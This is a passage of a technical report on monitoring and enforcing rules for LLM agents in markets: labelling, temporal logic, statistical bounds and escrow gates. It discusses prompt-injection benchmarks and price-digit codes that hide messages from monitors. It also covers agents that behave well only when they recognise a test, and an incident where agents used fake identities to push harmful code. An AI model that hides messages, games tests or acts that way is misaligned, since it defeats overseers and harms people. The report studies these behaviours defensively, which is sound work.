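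An error of this kind occurred in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the study of recorded attacks on agents that call tools. Its rules required an approval before every risky action, and its labeller looked for approvals by searching tool names for strings such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". "Slack" also contains this string, so the labeller mistook 595 calls that added or removed users of the messaging service Slack for approvals. Each of these calls kept the rules from flagging anything for the rest of its run. After the correction, the monitor flagged 63.9% of successful attacks in the Slack tasks, up from 40.3%.

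When a label is doubtful, the monitor can treat it like a lost message and output "undecided" unless every possible reading gives the same verdict. Kekatos and colleagues similarly add verdicts for probable results, so that a component whose outputs are guesses never produces a definite violation. Both approaches require the labeller to detect when a label is doubtful, which the program that searched for "ack" could not do.

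### Formal rules on recorded tool calls

The same study shows how much a monitor can detect when tool calls are typed but the record lacks other information. It replayed recordings from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC, through MonPoly without rerunning any agents. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. In STAC, an attacker leads the agent through a chain of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action.

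Five rules each required earlier approval for one class of action: deletions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changing settings or controlling devices. Keyword lists assigned each tool to one of these classes, and AgentDojo's labels determined which attacks had succeeded. To test the keywords, the authors labelled 54 tools by hand without looking at the monitor's results. The keywords put 47 of them in exactly the right class.

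The study also replayed R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

| Recordings | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

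All 136 missed STAC chains ended in an action outside the five classes, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter. Most of the unsafe R-Judge records were harmful because of what the agent wrote, for example bad advice or private information. A monitor that reads only tool names cannot detect such harm.

Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. This is good evidence that the monitors evaluated the rule correctly, but not that the labels are correct, since all four monitors used the same labels.

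Much of the monitor's temporal reasoning went unused on AgentDojo. Each run contains only one message from the user, at the start, so the user cannot approve a later action. The rule "no risky action without an earlier approval" therefore reduced to "no risky action", and a list of forbidden tools would have given the same verdicts. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations with language-model agents, where the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of runs. Market negotiations also have several turns, so their logs could contain the acceptances that such rules need.

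More specific rules did better. For the banking tasks, replacing "no payment without approval" with "no payment to an account that has not appeared before as a sender or recipient" reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79.2% to 70.0%. The figures for harmless runs come from only 25 runs with GPT-4o, but the reduction was consistent across the other models in the collection.

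The new rule had a weakness that matters for any market that mixes typed fields with prose. Its labeller recognised known accounts by their format, such as "recipient:" followed by an account number. When the authors added one line in this format with the attacker's account, 94% of the 403 previously flagged attacks passed as payments to a known account. They fixed this by accepting an account only if it came in the answer to a lookup that the agent had made. The added line then let no attacks through, and the rule still flagged as many as before. An attacker who could forge the lookup, or take over the tool that answers it, would still succeed.

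### Typed messages in a negotiation

Albayaydh and Zhao's main experiment shows how typed messages affect a negotiation in which two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other valued B twice as much as A. The best division gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods equally yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

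The agents negotiated in free prose, in typed messages, or in typed messages that a program checked before delivery. The program returned invalid messages to the sender, such as those that referred to a deadline that had already passed. This makes the check intrusive, though the same rules could be applied to a log afterwards. Each combination of model and message type had 30 negotiations.

| Model | Messages | Agreements found | Average share of the maximum value | Standard deviation |
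|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | prose | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | typed | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | typed and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | prose | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | typed | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | typed and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The averages include only negotiations in which the program found an agreement, and the standard deviations are in percentage points. Typed messages alone raised the agreements found to 100%, but at least part of the increase occurred because a program can read typed messages reliably. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that checking made the outcomes more consistent for both models. The evidence is fairly strong for Llama 3.1, but for Llama 4 Scout the drop from 6.6 to 5.8 is small enough to be chance in samples of 30.

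In the study's second-price auctions, valid and correctly labeled messages did not show whether bidders bid their true values. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. The winner bid exactly its value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The authors could see this difference only because they had assigned the values themselves.

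### Meanings that agents agree on privately

Even perfect labels capture only the public meaning of a message. Suppose the owners of B and C agree before the market opens that a price ending in 7 means "I will leave the next item to you." B then bids 47 for item 1, and the labeller correctly reports the bidder, item and price. B pays if it wins, and every formula about bids, awards and payments is true.

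The monitor observes only part of each run, so it cannot distinguish runs that produce the same record. Ferrando proves this limit for monitors in general. The messages could have been identical if B had bid 47 without any secret agreement.

The monitor's verdict on the public rules is still correct. B's bid commits B to paying 47 if it wins, whatever else the number means to C. An investigator would need evidence from outside the log, such as the owners' correspondence, to prove a breach of a rule against secret agreements.

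A market can, however, limit how much agents can hide in a message. If agents can freely choose the last two digits of a price, they can encode any of 100 secret messages, or about 6.6 bits. Accepting only multiples of 10 leaves one free digit, or 3.3 bits. A free-text field of just 20 letters can hold up to 94 bits, so removing such fields limits hidden messages far more than rounding prices does. Agents can also encode information in when they send a bid, unless the market collects all bids and releases them together. These rules also restrict honest traders, who can no longer bid 47 or explain that they need the goods this week.

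## What past runs say about a learned agent's future runs

Suppose a monitor with correct formulas and labels has checked 300 of seller A's auctions and found no violation. A buyer considering a bid in the next auction wants to know whether A will follow the rules again. The founding papers give little assurance that it will. Venkatraman and Singh write that checking executions can falsify but not verify the correctness of an agent's construction, because an agent that complied in one run may act improperly in other circumstances. Hoogendoorn and Gini likewise limit their results to the auctions they checked.

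### Refuting and verifying

The claim that A always complies covers every possible run, so a single violation refutes it and no number of clean runs proves it. Clean runs can still be good evidence about a conventional program. If the program is fixed, deterministic and without memory, it responds to the same messages in the same way every time, so one clean run shows that it will comply whenever that situation recurs. A learned agent may comply in a situation today and break the rule in the same situation tomorrow. It is therefore more useful to ask how high the agent's violation rate is, meaning the probability that a new run breaks a given rule.

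A claim about a rate is harder to refute than a claim about every run. One violation disproves the claim that A's violation rate is zero, but it is compatible with a rate of 1%. A seller with that rate has about a 10% chance of committing at least one violation in ten auctions.

Temporal logic can express claims about how likely an agent is to break a rule. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, include probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) among the languages for safety rules. In PCTL, the formula P<0.01(F violation) means that the probability of a run containing a violation is below 1%. A single trace cannot show whether this formula is true, because it concerns all the runs the agent might produce and how likely each one is. The survey also finds that runtime monitoring of language-model agents gives guarantees only for single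 steps or short horizons.

### Why the same agent behaves differently

A language model usually chooses each word at random, using probabilities it computes from the preceding text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, so the same input should give the same output.

A learned agent often behaves differently when given the same task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. The paper attributes the variation at temperature zero to how servers calculate. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on how many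 other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost equally probable, that digit can determine which one the agent writes, and the rest of the negotiation may go differently. Even A's owner may therefore be unable to replay an auction exactly.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. A few clean runs are therefore probably weaker evidence for a rule like G(award → O bid), which depends on the order of events, than for "the seller never bids", which depends only on which events occur.

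*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 traces of six models on 19 tasks that required software tools. When an agent's sequence of tools was more consistent, 90.2% of its results were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less consistent. Differences in the arguments of the tool calls were not significantly related to correctness. Such differences could not be assumed harmless in a market, because the price of a bid would be one of the arguments.

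An agent's behavior can also vary with the wording of what it reads. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased instructions without changing their meaning, many models did worse. In a market, counterparties write much of what an agent reads, so A may follow a rule with one buyer and break it with another who asks for the same thing in different words. An agent with memory may also draw a conclusion in one auction and apply it in the next hundred. Its owner can replace the underlying model at any time without sending a message that reveals the change.

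### The bound from a clean record

The most favourable case for the buyer is an agent that never changes, in auctions that are independent draws from the same mix of situations. Let p be the agent's violation rate. It completes n auctions without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we choose a small number α and solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n)

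If n independent runs with the same violation probability show no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate at confidence 1 − α is 1 − α^(1/n). With n = 300 and α = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. For large n, the 95% bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean auctions | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Probability of a violation in the next 100 auctions at that rate |
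|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If a seller breaks the rule at the bounding rate p, the next n auctions are all clean with probability α, because we chose p to give n clean auctions that probability. So with α = 5%, 300 clean auctions do not rule out a seller who has a 95% chance of breaking the rule at least once in the next 300.

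A's true rate may be much lower than the bound. The 95% means that if the rate were higher than the bound, a clean record of this length would have had a probability below 5%. It is not the probability that A's rate is below 1%. To calculate a probability for A, we need an assumption about how common careless sellers are. If every rate between 0 and 1 were equally likely before the first auction, the next 300 auctions would all be clean with probability 301/601, or about 50%. In a market where most sellers comply, the probability would be higher.

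The calculation assumes that the monitor detects every violation. If it independently misses a share m of the runs with a violation, the 300 clean verdicts bound only the rate of detected violations, (1 − m)·p, so the bound on p is 1%/(1 − m). Missing one in ten raises the bound to 1.1%. If the monitor misses every violation of a certain kind, a clean record gives no bound on the rate of that kind.

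### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking runs a system many times, checks a formula on each finished trace, and estimates the probability that the formula holds. It does not need a model of the agent if somebody can produce the runs. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of independent runs for estimating the violation rate to within ε with confidence 1 − α:

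n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this is 18,445 runs. The number is much larger than 300 because it has to be enough for any true rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most.

Language models make each run slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) used the statistical model checker MultiVeStA to estimate the share of "happy" agents at each of 60 steps in a simulation where a language model controlled one agent. Twenty simulations were enough for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1, but they took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the version without a language model. At that speed, 300 simulations would take about 37 hours.

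Twenty runs were enough there because the results varied little. The same reasoning fails for rare violations. If none of 20 auctions has a violation, the measured variation is zero and a standard confidence interval for the violation rate shrinks to zero, although the correct 95% upper bound is 14%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same point about agents that pass or fail every attempt at a task. The estimated error is then zero, but the true probability of passing may not be one or zero.

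One can also learn a model from the traces and calculate the violation rate from it. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It samples traces until the estimated probabilities are within a chosen error limit at a chosen confidence level. But the chain contains only states that occurred in the sampled traces, so it leaves out any kind of violation that never occurred in them.

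All these calculations require runs produced on demand. An agent's owner can produce them on a test server, but a market operator has to either wait for real auctions or make the check intrusive by setting up test auctions.

### Sequential tests

Since auctions arrive one at a time, the operator may want to stop as soon as the evidence suffices, but waiting for a long clean streak is the wrong way to decide when. If a market gives a badge to every seller with 300 clean auctions in a row, a seller with a violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of earning it in its first 300 auctions. But if the count restarts after each violation, the seller will almost certainly earn the badge eventually, after about 1,900 auctions on average.

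Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this error by counting all the evidence so far. Suppose the operator wants to accept sellers with a violation rate of 0.5% and reject those with a rate of 2%, with an error probability of about 5% in each case. The test keeps a score, which starts at zero:

- A clean auction adds ln(0.98/0.995) ≈ −0.0152.
- An auction with a violation adds ln(0.02/0.005) ≈ 1.386.
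- The operator accepts the seller when the score falls to −ln 19 ≈ −2.94 and rejects it when the score rises to 2.94.

A seller without violations passes after 194 auctions. For each violation, the seller needs about 91 more clean auctions to pass, and a third violation within the first 80 auctions leads to rejection. The test therefore saves time in clear cases, but it still assumes that runs are independent and that the violation rate is constant.

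### What repeated trials have found

Tests in which agents repeat the same tasks show how far real agents are from having one constant rate. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had each language-model agent attempt 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and changing bookings, 20 times each.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
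|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The last column is pass^k with k = 20. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), this measure comes from τ-bench, the collection of customer-service conversations. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability ρ, all k succeed with probability ρᵏ.

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its probability of completing a given task 20 times in a row would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. It succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half of the tasks, so its chance of success depended heavily on the task. On the remaining tasks, its average success rate was 36%. Even on a task with 20 successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same bound.

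These figures measure success, and an agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. But if violations are distributed as unevenly as failures, a seller may never break a rule in ordinary auctions and still break rules often in one unusual kind of auction. The simulated customers in the study also worded their replies differently from attempt to attempt, so the variation comes partly from them, as it would in a market.

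Repeated runs in similar situations provide less evidence than the same number of runs in different situations. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate. The correct standard error for performance on new tasks is 0.073, because the data contain only 20 different tasks. Similarly, suppose A's 300 clean auctions involved ten buyers, with 30 auctions each, and A's behaviour depends entirely on the buyer. The auctions then count as ten independent observations, and the upper bound for a new buyer is 26% instead of 1%.

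Recent progress has not made agents' results repeatable. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both tried twice to reconstruct each of 18 electronic circuits from experiments on their pins. When the models were not told a circuit's function, their two scores for it differed by about 15 percentage points on average for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Claude Opus 5.5. Two attempts at 18 tasks are too few to give precise rates, and reconstructing circuits is very different from trading.

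Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer rule violations among the latest models in customer-service tasks. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. They used a language model to identify violations, so the counts may contain labelling errors.

### When future runs come from a different distribution

All the bounds above assume that future runs come from the same distribution as past ones. To see how much depends on this, let P be the probability distribution of past runs, Q the distribution of future runs, and V the set of runs that break the rule. The total variation distance δ between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of runs. Since V is one such set,

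Q(V) ≤ P(V) + δ

The upper bound on the future violation rate is therefore

1 − α^(1/n) + δ

If δ is 0.05, the bound is 6% after 300 clean auctions and 5% after a million. More past runs reduce only the first part of the bound. They cannot determine δ, because it also depends on future runs.

Knowledge from outside the traces can sometimes limit δ. Suppose A is unchanged, but the share of auctions with only one buyer will rise from 1% to 30%. If nothing else changes, δ is at most 0.29, so the bound rises from 1% to 30%. A seller that cheats in half of its single-buyer auctions would commit violations in 0.5% of all auctions before the change and 15% afterwards. Before the change, it would have had a 22% chance of completing 300 auctions without a violation.

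The operator can also calculate a separate bound for each kind of auction. If three of the 300 clean auctions had a single buyer, the 95% bound for that kind is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The bound is high because the record, though long, contains little evidence about single-buyer auctions.

**Model updates.** An update can change an agent's behaviour in every situation. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that when an owner replaces a model, the rules can stay the same but the probabilities of compliance must come from new traces. So if A's first ten auctions after an update are clean, they support a bound of 26%, however long its earlier record was.

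Runs can be independent and identically distributed even with token sampling, the random choice of words, just as throws of a die are despite their varying results. The same paper therefore goes too far in saying that token sampling makes this standard assumption untenable. Memory and contact between agents make runs dependent, while updates and new situations change their distribution.

**New instructions and tasks.** In Garra's pricing experiment, average prices for the same model exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with one set of instructions and 29% with another. If these estimates are right, the distance δ between the two is at least 0.47. New tasks can have an equally large effect. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8.3% at car-insurance tasks.

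**Adapting counterparties.** Suppose one wording in a thousand makes A accept a late bid. Buyers who do not know this use the wording in 0.1% of auctions, so there is a 74% chance that A accepts no late bid in 300 auctions. Once a buyer discovers the wording, it can use it in every auction and tell others. A record from before the discovery contains no evidence of how A responds to buyers who look for weaknesses. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude such attacks from their measurements.

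**Rare cases with high stakes.** A violation rate counts a sale for 10 and a sale for 10,000 equally. If only one of A's 300 clean auctions was for 10,000, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate for sales of that size is 95%. A dishonest owner can exploit this by behaving well in many cheap sales and then defaulting on an expensive one. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could look good in an average even if it causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

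### Agents that recognise a test

Operators could run test auctions to gather more evidence about unusual situations, but an agent may behave differently in a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of tests and always complies in those, but behaves in the other tests as it does in real auctions. If its violation rate in real auctions is p, its rate in tests is (1 − r)·p. After 300 tests without a violation, the upper bound on p is 1%/(1 − r). That bound is 10% if the agent recognises nine tests in ten, and there is no bound if it recognises all of them. Operators cannot determine r from the test results.

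A non-intrusive monitor has an advantage here because it reads real auctions and leaves no sign in the messages. The owners probably know that the market keeps logs, but this does not make future auctions differ from past ones if the market monitors all of them. They do differ if the market checks new sellers only during their first 300 auctions.

An agent that believes it is in a test may also behave worse, for example because it thinks no real person can suffer harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to consider this possibility in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity exercise that seven models attempted in 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst incident, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and then used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve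 it, but the maintainer refused.

| Agents | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Probability that ten independent runs at this rate are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 43% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 75% |
| the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | not estimated |

At the overall rate, a tester who did only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But none of the models matched that rate, and a tester would have been much more likely to miss the behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in Mythos 5. The clean results for the other five models are also weak evidence. At least one of them had no more than eight runs, and eight clean runs give an upper bound of 31% on the rate of the behaviour.

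The figures in the last column also hold only if runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. When violations cluster like this, a short series of runs is more likely to contain none than the figures indicate.

The rates also do not apply directly to ordinary use. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents thought they were being tested, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. A market that relies on written rules has the same problem, because a monitor checks only the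 rules that someone thought to write.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives guarantees about a new run without assuming any particular probability distribution. It assumes that the past runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. This condition is slightly weaker than requiring the runs to be independent and drawn from the same distribution.

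Suppose a market has recorded how long buyers took to pay in 99 auctions. If the next auction is exchangeable with these, its delay is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 delays, apart from ties. The chance that it exceeds the 95th shortest recorded delay is therefore at most 5%. If the 95th shortest delay was three days, the market can predict that the next buyer will pay within three days, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

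The same reasoning applies to a rule that each run either keeps or breaks. If exactly one of 301 exchangeable auctions breaks the rule, the probability that it is the last one is 1/301. The probability that the first 300 auctions keep the rule and the next one breaks it is therefore at most 1/301, or about 0.33%.

The probability that a seller builds a clean record and then breaks the rule is easy to confuse with the violation rate of a seller who already has a clean record. Suppose every seller in a market has a 1% chance of breaking the rule in each auction. About 4.9% of them complete 300 clean auctions, and 1% of those break the rule in the next one, so the combined probability is about 0.05%. A buyer who has already chosen a seller with a clean record still faces a 1% risk.

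Exchangeability fails after a model update or when buyers learn from earlier auctions. A version of the method for known shifts gives more weight to past runs that resemble future ones. It works when the market operator knows how the mix of auctions is changing, for instance that more will have a single buyer, and has past runs of that kind. It cannot correct for a change in how the agent responds to the same situation.

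Another version adjusts its predictions after each error so that the long-run share of errors stays near 5% even if the distribution changes. If buyers start to pay later, it might predict payment within five days instead of three. The predictions become reliable again on average, but the seller still gets the money later, and the method gives no guarantee for the next auction. The market cannot adjust a fixed payment deadline in the same way, by extending it whenever buyers miss it.

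### Drift detection

Drift detectors look for a change in the runs instead of assuming there is none. One common type uses the score from the sequential test but never lets it fall below zero, so a long clean past cannot offset recent violations. Suppose A's violation rate rises from 0.5% to 2% after an update, and the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches 4. From zero, that takes at least three violations. At the new rate, three violations take 150 auctions on average, and the alarm can come later because clean auctions in between lower the score. A lower threshold would give earlier alarms but also more false ones.

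A detector can react before the first violation if it tracks features that change more visibly, such as message length, event order or price distribution. Many alarms will then be caused by harmless changes, such as a seller starting to write longer messages. No alarm means only that the tracked features have not changed noticeably.

*GardenBench* (2026) repeats the same prompts at the same time each day to record how a model's answers vary and drift. Because the prompts do not change, they cannot explain changes in the answers. A market could similarly send every seller a standard test offer each morning, but this would be intrusive, and a seller could learn to recognise the offer.

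Even frequent checks can miss a change that affects only rare situations. Suppose an update makes A cheat whenever there is a single buyer, which happens in 1% of auctions. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 50 auctions after the update has a single buyer. In that case, the traces could be exactly what the old version would have produced, so no detector that uses only these traces could tell the two versions apart.

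## Checking and blocking during each new run

The platform may not be able to predict much about Seller A's next auction from its past ones, but it can check the next one while it takes place. It can use a monitor to report a violation that has happened, warn of one that seems likely, or block a message that would cause one.

### Reporting, warning and blocking

| Use | What the market gains | What it has to assume | Non-intrusive |
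|---|---|---|---|
| report | evidence for compensation or exclusion | The record is complete and the labels are correct. | yes |
| warn | time to act before the violation | In addition, this run resembles the earlier runs behind the warning. | until somebody acts on the warning |
| block | The violation does not happen. | The labels are correct, every relevant message passes the monitor, and stopping a message does no greater harm. | no |

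In this report, a gate is a monitor that can block messages. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, describes such monitors as proxies that wrap around a system and can suppress its messages or insert new ones. A platform can also let a violation happen and then limit the damage, which Cassar calls runtime adaptation. For example, it can suspend a seller after an early award.

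### Which rules a gate can enforce

A useful gate has to be sound, so that no violation gets through, and transparent, so that it leaves lawful runs unchanged. Either is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or nothing. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) first precisely characterised the rules that monitors can enforce. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) summarises the result as follows. A monitor that can only stop an execution can enforce safety properties and no others, where a safety property is one for which every violation is visible in a finite part of the trace.

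The rule against early awards is easy to enforce. If A sends an award before the time for considering bids, the gate withholds it, and lawful awards pass unchanged.

Ray (2026), however, proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that no gate can enforce a rule such as "every award eventually leads to a payment" if it has to judge each action before the action takes effect. Suppose A sends an award to C. If the gate lets the award through, C may never pay, so the gate is not sound. If the gate blocks the award, C might have paid, so the gate is not transparent.

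In theory, a monitor that can hold messages back has more options, such as keeping the award until the payment arrives and then delivering both. But C will not pay before learning that it has won. Khoury and Hallé quote the same objection about email, that a monitor cannot pretend to send a message and wait for the reply.

Adding a deadline does not let the gate enforce payment. "The winner pays within three days" is a safety property, but it is violated when three days pass without a payment, and the gate can neither stop time from passing nor pay on C's behalf. Ray's theorem that gates can enforce safety properties does not cover this case, because in its model only an agent's action can break a rule. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé also consider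 whether the monitor can perform the action itself.

| Type of action | Monitor can prevent it | Monitor can perform it | Market example |
|---|---|---|---|
| controllable | yes | yes | a transfer from a deposit held by the platform |
| suppressible | yes | no | an award by the seller |
| insertable | no | yes | extra waiting time before the platform processes a request |
| observable | no | no | a bank transfer outside the market |

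A payment from C's own account through the platform is suppressible. The platform can stop it but cannot make it on C's behalf.

### How escrow changes the rule

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money or goods until a condition is met. Suppose A sells a software licence key:

1. A deposits the key with the platform before making the offer.
2. A awards the item to C.
3. C pays the platform.
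4. The platform releases the key to C and the money to A.

The market no longer relies on G(award → F payment). For each item, the gate enforces

G(release → O payment)

This is a safety property, and the only event it forbids is a release that the platform controls. The gate's guarantee covers every possible sequence of messages and does not depend on C's record, so it holds after a model update and against a buyer that behaved well only during tests.

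The new rule guarantees less than the old one because C can still refuse to pay. A then keeps the key but has wasted an auction, and the second-highest bidder may have bought elsewhere. The market can prevent this by requiring each bidder to deposit enough money to cover its bid. The platform can then take the price from the winner's deposit, so payment becomes a controllable action and the platform can enforce the original rule. However, bidders tie up money even in auctions they lose, and the size of a deposit shows the platform an upper limit on the bid.

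Physical goods are harder because the platform cannot deliver the parcel itself. It can hold C's money and enforce G(payout → O delivery), where a courier reports the delivery. If the courier's report is wrong, or the parcel contains the wrong item, the gate still pays A. The market also needs a rule for refunding C when no delivery report arrives. The platform can enforce a deadline for this refund because it can issue the refund itself.

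Escrow protects only against the violations its formula describes. It also fails if A can deliver the key to C by some other route, or if a forged message can set "payment" to true.

### Early warnings from earlier runs

When a gate cannot enforce a rule, a warning may still help. *ProbGuard* learns a Markov chain from earlier traces and uses it to estimate, for each state, the probability that an agent will follow a rule from then on. It intervenes when the probability for the agent's current state falls below a threshold θ.

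Suppose *ProbGuard* were applied to late payments, using data from 20 past awards in which 16 buyers paid at once and four needed a reminder. Of those four, three then paid and one defaulted. By default, *ProbGuard* adds one to the count of every transition that its designers consider possible, so that it does not treat rare events as impossible.

| State | Next state | Count | Estimated probability |
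|---|---|---|---|
| awarded | paid | 16 | 17/22 ≈ 0.77 |
| awarded | reminded | 4 | 5/22 ≈ 0.23 |
| reminded | paid | 3 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| reminded | defaulted | 1 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |

Just after an award, the estimated probability that the buyer pays is 0.77 + 0.23 · 0.67 ≈ 0.92. After a reminder it is 0.67. With θ = 0.7, the monitor therefore warns about every buyer who needs a reminder, although three of the four such buyers in the record paid. If none of the four had defaulted, the estimated risk of default would still be 1/6, entirely because of the added counts.

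The estimate also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant, so a buyer that has just lost its funding gets the same estimate as any other buyer that has been reminded. Because the chain is built from old runs, its warnings, like a clean record, can be unreliable once the agent or its situation changes.

*ProbGuard* reports tests on a driving simulator and on household agents built on GPT-4o-mini. It learns each chain from only 30 traces. By the paper's own analysis, keeping the error of the estimate within 0.1 at 95% confidence requires 185 to 1,016 traces in the driving scenarios and 530 to 100,000 for the household tasks. The paper acknowledges this shortfall and presents the experiments as a test of practical usefulness.

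In the driving scenarios, the monitor gave a warning before every violation. But the share of safe traces with a false alarm rose with the threshold θ, from 0% at 0.3 to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.7, the warnings therefore didn't distinguish safe traces from unsafe ones. At 0.3, they came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, which was too late to be useful in some scenarios.

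For the household agents, the authors compared stopping the agent with adding a warning to its instructions.

| Response to a predicted violation | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved most of its usefulness, but one run in seven was still unsafe. In a market, the platform could instead warn the counterparty, who might ask for a deposit before shipping. This doesn't require access to the agent, but if the alarm is false, an honest trader loses a sale or gets worse terms.

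### AgentLTL as a score, a gate and a training signal

Besides grading finished runs and checking runs in progress, AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, can help to train an agent. For grading, each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If the rules have weights 5, 3 and 2, an agent that breaks only the second scores 0.7. The score is useful for comparing agents, but it depends on how the weights are chosen, and an agent can score high despite seriously violating a rule with a low weight.

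During a run, AgentLTL can reject a tool call that comes before a required step, but it checks "eventually" rules only after the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on twelve workflow templates, such as loops and branching procedures, at five levels of difficulty. They ran each model 360 times in each of three settings. In the baseline, nothing intervened. Under block-and-warn, the program stopped a call that broke a rule and explained why, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. Soft-block ended the run if the agent kept breaking the same rule, with escalation after three violations.

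| Model | Baseline score | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |

Block-and-warn raised the score of five models and slightly lowered it for the two that had complied best without help. Agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, so most of the improvement came from explaining the mistake. Three models scored lowest under soft-block (the paper's text gives the number as four, but its figures show three). Elkoussy and Perez attribute the poor results to forced termination, because an agent whose run ends early cannot correct its mistake.

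Most failures concerned the order of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of baseline runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls, so checking only the answers would have missed this problem.

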